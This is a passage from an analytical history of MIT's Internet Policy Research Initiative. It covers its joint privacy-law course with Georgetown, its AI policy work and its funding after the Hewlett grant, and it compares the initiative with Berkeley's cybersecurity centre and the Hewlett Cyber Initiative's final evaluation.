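The initiative found it easier to keep its promise to train people. In 2015 MIT and Georgetown University's law school began a joint course in which engineering and law students drafted privacy legislation. The course originally aimed to produce model privacy laws for US states. Weitzner and Abelson taught the MIT half, and David Vladeck and Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown's privacy centre taught the other, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

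The course started with a day at MIT that Weitzner called a "boot camp" on privacy law and technology. MIT says the two classes then met weekly by video. Each team of two law students and two engineers spent the semester drafting a bill about one technology or problem, then pitched it to a panel of experts. Georgetown Law's *Joint course* lists bills on police use of location data, body cameras, smart cities, the surveillance of immigrants and the privacy of broadband customers.

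Writing a bill is a good exercise for this purpose because it forces each side to be precise. A lawyer may want to ban the police from tracking a phone without a warrant, for instance, but an engineer will ask whether the ban covers a phone's connections to nearby masts, which the network needs to deliver calls. A definition that is too broad outlaws ordinary phone service, and one that is too narrow lets the police get the same information another way. The Stop Online Piracy Act had suffered from a lack of this kind of conversation.

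The classes were small. Weitzner told the Ford Foundation (2019) that about 12 computer science students and 12 law students took part each year, while MIT puts the figure at 15 of each. Georgetown dates the course from 2015 to 2019. If it ran once a year, it taught roughly 60 to 75 MIT students and as many law students. That is a useful number for a field as small as this one was in 2014, though not many for a university of MIT's size. How many went on to work in policy matters more, but there seem to be no public figures on this.

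IPRI also offered Foundations of Information Policy, an MIT course meant to help engineering students better understand the social effects of what they build. The course was probably easier to keep going because it did not depend on a partner in another city.

MIT CSAIL reports that law journals picked up some of the final projects from the joint course and that state legislatures requested some, but it does not name the legislatures or the bills. The requests are encouraging, but legislative staff ask for many documents, and showing that the students changed anything would require comparing a student draft with an enacted law. The course still served its main purpose by teaching students something that neither an engineering degree nor a law degree usually covers.

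### The turn to AI

IPRI held the first MIT AI Policy Congress in January 2019, in the last year of its founding grant. MIT CSAIL's *MIT AI Policy Congress* advertised a day of "agenda-setting conversation" about how to combine the benefits of AI with the obligations of public trust. The subjects included transport, manufacturing, jobs, criminal justice and war.

The congress had seven panels and 25 speakers, including two former White House chiefs of staff, former cabinet secretaries and people from industry, civil society and universities, according to Biometric Update's *Inaugural MIT AI Policy Congress promotes government engagement*. This impressive list showed how well IPRI's leaders could use their government connections. But seven panels in one day left little time for any one subject, and many of the speakers had already left office. Such a meeting can introduce people and help them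 choose research questions, but it cannot supply the metrics that policymakers lack, and its influence on later policy is hard to trace.

IPRI's research on AI was narrower and belonged to the area first called "machine understanding", which MIT's course catalogue now calls "machine explanation and accountability". If a self-driving car swerves into a cyclist, for example, investigators need to know what the car detected and why it swerved before they can decide whether to blame the manufacturer, the owner or nobody.

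This continues Weitzner's earlier work on accountable systems, but it is harder. Those systems checked whether people's use of data followed written rules. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so there may be no written rule to check its decision against. It can also produce an explanation that sounds convincing but does not match the calculation behind the decision. A court that relied on such an explanation could blame the wrong person, so researchers have to check that an explanation is accurate as well as easy to understand.

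## Funding and standing after the founding grant

The founding grant averaged $3 million a year over 60 months and ended in November 2019, ten months after the AI Policy Congress. On 3 June 2021, Hewlett made a 12-month bridge grant of $1 million.

### The bridge grant and the Schwarzman College of Computing

With $3 million a year, IPRI could fund research projects around MIT. In May 2017 alone, it gave $1.5 million to five of them. The $1 million bridge grant would probably have covered little beyond IPRI's own staff, students and events.

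According to the Hewlett Foundation's *For The Establishment Of The Cybersecurity Policy Initiative* (2021), the money was for IPRI's research, teaching and outreach in the Schwarzman College of Computing "as long-term funding for those functions is solidified". The college was new. MIT had committed it to addressing the social, ethical and policy effects of computing, and it was hiring 50 faculty members. Hewlett wrote that IPRI had played "the central role" in the college's policy work since 2020, by leading AI policy research across the university and by launching a programme on data and privacy. (The title of the grant was less up to date, since the initiative had dropped that name in 2015.)

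"Central role" may be generous. Foundations write these descriptions to explain their grants, often with the applicant's help, and the college might have described its policy work differently. Moving IPRI's work towards the college still made sense, because IPRI already had the links between engineers and social scientists that the college wanted, and a college could support it for longer than a foundation that planned to leave the field in 2023. Hewlett did not mention any promise by MIT to take over the cost.

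As part of the college's work, Hewlett also funded a joint position in computer science and economics at MIT to bring behavioural science into computer science. The position could strengthen the social science side, which was thin at IPRI, but the money would not pay the people who ran the initiative.

It is unclear from Hewlett's description of the bridge grant what paid for IPRI between the two grants, or after the bridge grant ended in June 2022. The professors had their own posts and could apply for project funding. Funders also often give universities extra time to spend the rest of a grant, so the founding grant may have lasted beyond its official term. From 2021 there was another possible source of funding, which the initiative did not have in 2015.

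### Company members

On 6 April 2021, two months before the bridge grant, CSAIL and IPRI launched a programme called Future of Data, Trust, and Privacy. Weitzner directs it with Srini Devadas, an MIT professor who works on computer security and applied cryptography. The founding members were the insurers American Family Insurance and MassMutual and the bank Capital One, according to MIT News' *MIT launches new data privacy-focused initiative*.

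The programme covers databases, cryptography, machine learning, ways of moving data between services, and how people interact with computers. Weitzner wanted to shorten the time between a new policy and the software needed to carry it out. For example, a privacy law may give customers the right to have their data deleted, but a company that has copied its records into dozens of databases must first build software to find every copy. Devadas wanted organisations to analyse their data together while keeping it private, which was also the purpose of SCRAM. The member companies hoped for help with changing laws and for tools to make compliance easier.

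Future of Data is one of CSAIL's "initiatives", which are programmes that companies pay to join. According to MIT CSAIL Alliances' *General Information* (2024), a brochure from the office that handles the laboratory's dealings with companies, each member company gets a seat on an executive board with the laboratory's director and the heads of the initiative. The board writes descriptions of problems that have no commercial solution yet and sends them to the whole laboratory. Researchers reply with proposals, and the board votes on which to support, typically choosing five to ten a year.

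In January 2025, joining one initiative cost $180,000 to $250,000, with an initial commitment of three years, according to MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Alliance Benefits* (2025). The price list gives no period for this fee, but it is probably annual, like the fees for the office's cheaper memberships. At those prices, Future of Data's three founding members would bring in $540,000 to $750,000 a year, at most a quarter of what the founding grant had provided annually. An initiative generally has 8 to 12 companies, according to MIT CSAIL Alliances' *MIT CSAIL Slide Deck*, and twelve paying the top price would bring in $3 million a year, the same as the founding grant. But the board can spend the money on proposals from anywhere in CSAIL, so even a full consortium would not replace a grant that IPRI controlled.

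The companies' role also changed IPRI's position, since Hewlett had wanted policy research free of company influence. Insurers and banks hold large amounts of personal data and have an interest in how strict privacy law is. Members with a vote are likely to prefer research that makes the law cheaper to follow over research on whether it should be stricter. MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Governance*, a page about Future of Data, describes a weaker role for the companies, in which an executive committee offers "input" on problems, tools and conference agendas. The committee includes the executive directors of CSAIL and IPRI as well as the companies.

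There is a good case for working with companies on tools. SCRAM needed their data, and researchers who never talk to banks may work on problems that banks don't have. Company money is less suitable for funding advice to governments. If Apple and Google had been paying members in 2015, James Comey could easily have dismissed *Keys Under Doormats* as serving its funders' interests.

Future of Data was still running at the end of 2023, when MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Engagement Report* (2023) called it a "joint effort" of CSAIL and IPRI. In February 2024, CSAIL Alliances listed it as one of three current initiatives. CSAIL's initiatives generally last three to five years, so it would end between April 2024 and April 2026. American Family Insurance is on CSAIL Alliances' 2026 member list, but the list covers all kinds of membership, so the company may be paying for one other than Future of Data.

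### IPRI in 2026

IPRI still exists in name, and Weitzner still leads it. His MIT CSAIL profile, updated on 2 September 2025, describes him as IPRI's founding director, the holder of a named research chair at the laboratory, and a teacher of Internet policy in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. MIT's course catalogue also lists IPRI as a group at CSAIL.

Weitzner counted 38 publications and 15 public speeches for 2017, but recent work under the IPRI name is much harder to find. MIT CSAIL's online collection of IPRI papers lists, under recent submissions, a September 2021 proposal for a "ransomware readiness index" to measure how well prepared firms and governments are and whether they are improving. The proposal was close to what Weitzner had promised in 2014. MIT's events calendar shows no upcoming events or recent activity for IPRI.

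Each of these signs is weak. Researchers often publish without putting their work in a university collection, and the calendar page has one follower, so IPRI may never have used it much. Directory pages are also weak evidence that IPRI is busy. MIT CSAIL last updated its entry for IPRI in February 2019, and an undated page on MIT's Future of Data website lists Taylor Reynolds as running IPRI from day to day. I think IPRI has shrunk from a well-funded centre to a name for part of what Weitzner and his colleagues do at CSAIL.

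This would not mean that the laboratory has given up policy research. CSAIL sorts its researchers into nine communities, and an undated slide from the Alliances office lists Weitzner as the leader of Computing and Society. Policy research now has an established place in the laboratory. It lacked one in 2015, which is partly why a policy group needed a separate name and budget then.

IPRI's place in the Schwarzman College is less clear. Weitzner's 2025 profile lists posts at CSAIL, IPRI and the department, but none at the college. He may well contribute to the college's policy work without a title, but the "central role" of 2021 does not seem to have become a formal position.

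### Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

Stanford's grant ended in November 2017, after three years. Berkeley is a closer comparison because it received the same sum as MIT over the same five years, and by 2023 Berkeley was clearly ahead in raising money. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's 2023 annual report, *An Eye on the Future*, shows a busy centre that had kept its original name and had close ties to the School of Information. Ann Cleaveland was executive director, and the school's interim dean, Marti Hearst, was about to become faculty director.

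The centre had kept to its original plan of studying possible futures. In 2023 it ran workshops in places including Dubai, Delhi, Kigali and Singapore on what digital security might look like in 2030, and published the results in December. About five years earlier it had started an AI Security Initiative, which wrote guidance on managing the risks of general-purpose AI systems. The centre also helped run a fellowship for graduate students working on AI policy.

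The Berkeley centre's most successful fundraising idea was the cybersecurity clinic. From 2018, Berkeley students gave free security help to charities, city governments and other organisations that could not afford to defend themselves. The centre then co-founded a consortium of universities with similar clinics. In June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million to bring the number of clinics in the United States to 20 by 2025. Most of the money was for other universities, but Berkeley received some to expand its own clinic.

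The centre also thanked Craig Newmark Philanthropies for several years of support, four companies (Fortinet, Meta, Okta and Repsol) for backing the 2030 project, and other funders including the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute. Hewlett added to the centre's reserves in 2023. Reserves are more useful to a centre than a 12-month grant because its managers can keep staff between projects.

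The list of donors in the annual report is hard evidence that other funders were willing to pay for a centre that Hewlett had started, even though such reports are partly appeals for donations and dwell on successes. The clinics probably helped because donors can easily see that students learn a trade and a local charity gets safer computers. IPRI's course with Georgetown also gave students real problems, but a draft bill only helps people once a legislature passes it. Berkeley's centre has its own problem with independence, since its donors include Google and Meta, which cyber policy is meant to regulate. Foundations and individuals also gave money, so the centre depended less on any one donor.

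### The end of Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

The Hewlett Foundation always intended its Cyber Initiative to be temporary. In 2017 it renewed the initiative for a second and last period, to the end of 2023, which brought total planned funding to more than $132 million, according to the foundation. The final total was $163.6 million, with $157 million in 344 grants and $6.6 million in 74 contracts, according to the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the consulting firm Informing Change wrote for the foundation.

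The three university grants of 2014 made up $45 million, or 29 percent, of the grant money. The other 341 grants averaged about $330,000 each. After 2017 Hewlett gave larger and longer grants to a few think tanks, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the R Street Institute. In 2022 and 2023 it gave $5 million to $6 million each to four institutions that mainly serve minority students: Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College. Hewlett therefore still had money for universities after IPRI's bridge grant ended, but it wanted to widen the range of people entering the field, an aim that another large grant to MIT would not have served.

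Informing Change began work in the summer of 2022. It reviewed Hewlett's internal memos, earlier evaluations and outside studies of the field, and used survey data another firm had collected from grantees. It also interviewed foundation staff, a sample of grantees, consultants who had supported the programme, and people at other funders.

It found that enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and that other universities had set up programmes of their own, as Larry Kramer had hoped in 2014. Interviewees agreed that Hewlett deserved at least part of the credit. Many were confident that the academic centres would last, but Informing Change was unsure whether the think tanks had enough money to last. Employers' demand for graduates with this training was still low, and grantees thought the gap between technical and policy experts had narrowed but not closed.

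The executive summary is optimistic about the universities as a group, but that optimism fits IPRI poorly. Universities rarely close a centre outright, because keeping its name in the catalogue costs almost nothing. A better test of survival is whether the centre still has staff, students and a budget, and by that test Berkeley's centre did far better than MIT's.

Some interviewees also suggested that Hewlett's generosity had put off other funders, who may have concluded from the size of its early grants that their money wasn't needed. These interviewees thought more funders would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the start. The 2014 plan relied on other funders joining in, though the tax deadline had left Hewlett no time to look for partners that autumn.

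The suggestion that Hewlett's money deterred other donors is plausible, particularly for MIT, which few donors would think of as poor. But it is a guess about donors who mostly were not consulted. To test it, an evaluator would have to ask foundations that considered funding cyber policy and decided against it. Informing Change also saw a counterargument: few foundations will risk money on work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure, so one had to go first. Berkeley later attracted other donors, so Hewlett's money did not deter everyone.

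The evaluation calls for some caution because Hewlett commissioned it, and much of the evidence came from interviews with the foundation's own staff and with people it had paid. Grantees expressed "immense gratitude", so they are not the best judges of what would have happened without the money. Interest in the subject would have grown anyway after the hacks of Sony Pictures and the Democratic National Committee and the WannaCry attack. An evaluator could have compared the funded universities with similar ones that received no grant, but three large grants are too few for that comparison to show much.

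When the Hewlett Foundation closed the programme, it wrote in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that it was confident its work had been "indispensable" in building the field, but that "proving that is more challenging". It said it had both created and benefited from a wave of interest in cyber policy. It also said that its consultants, Informing Change, had backed the view that the programme played a "unique and critical role", though their executive summary used a more modest phrase, "significant impacts".
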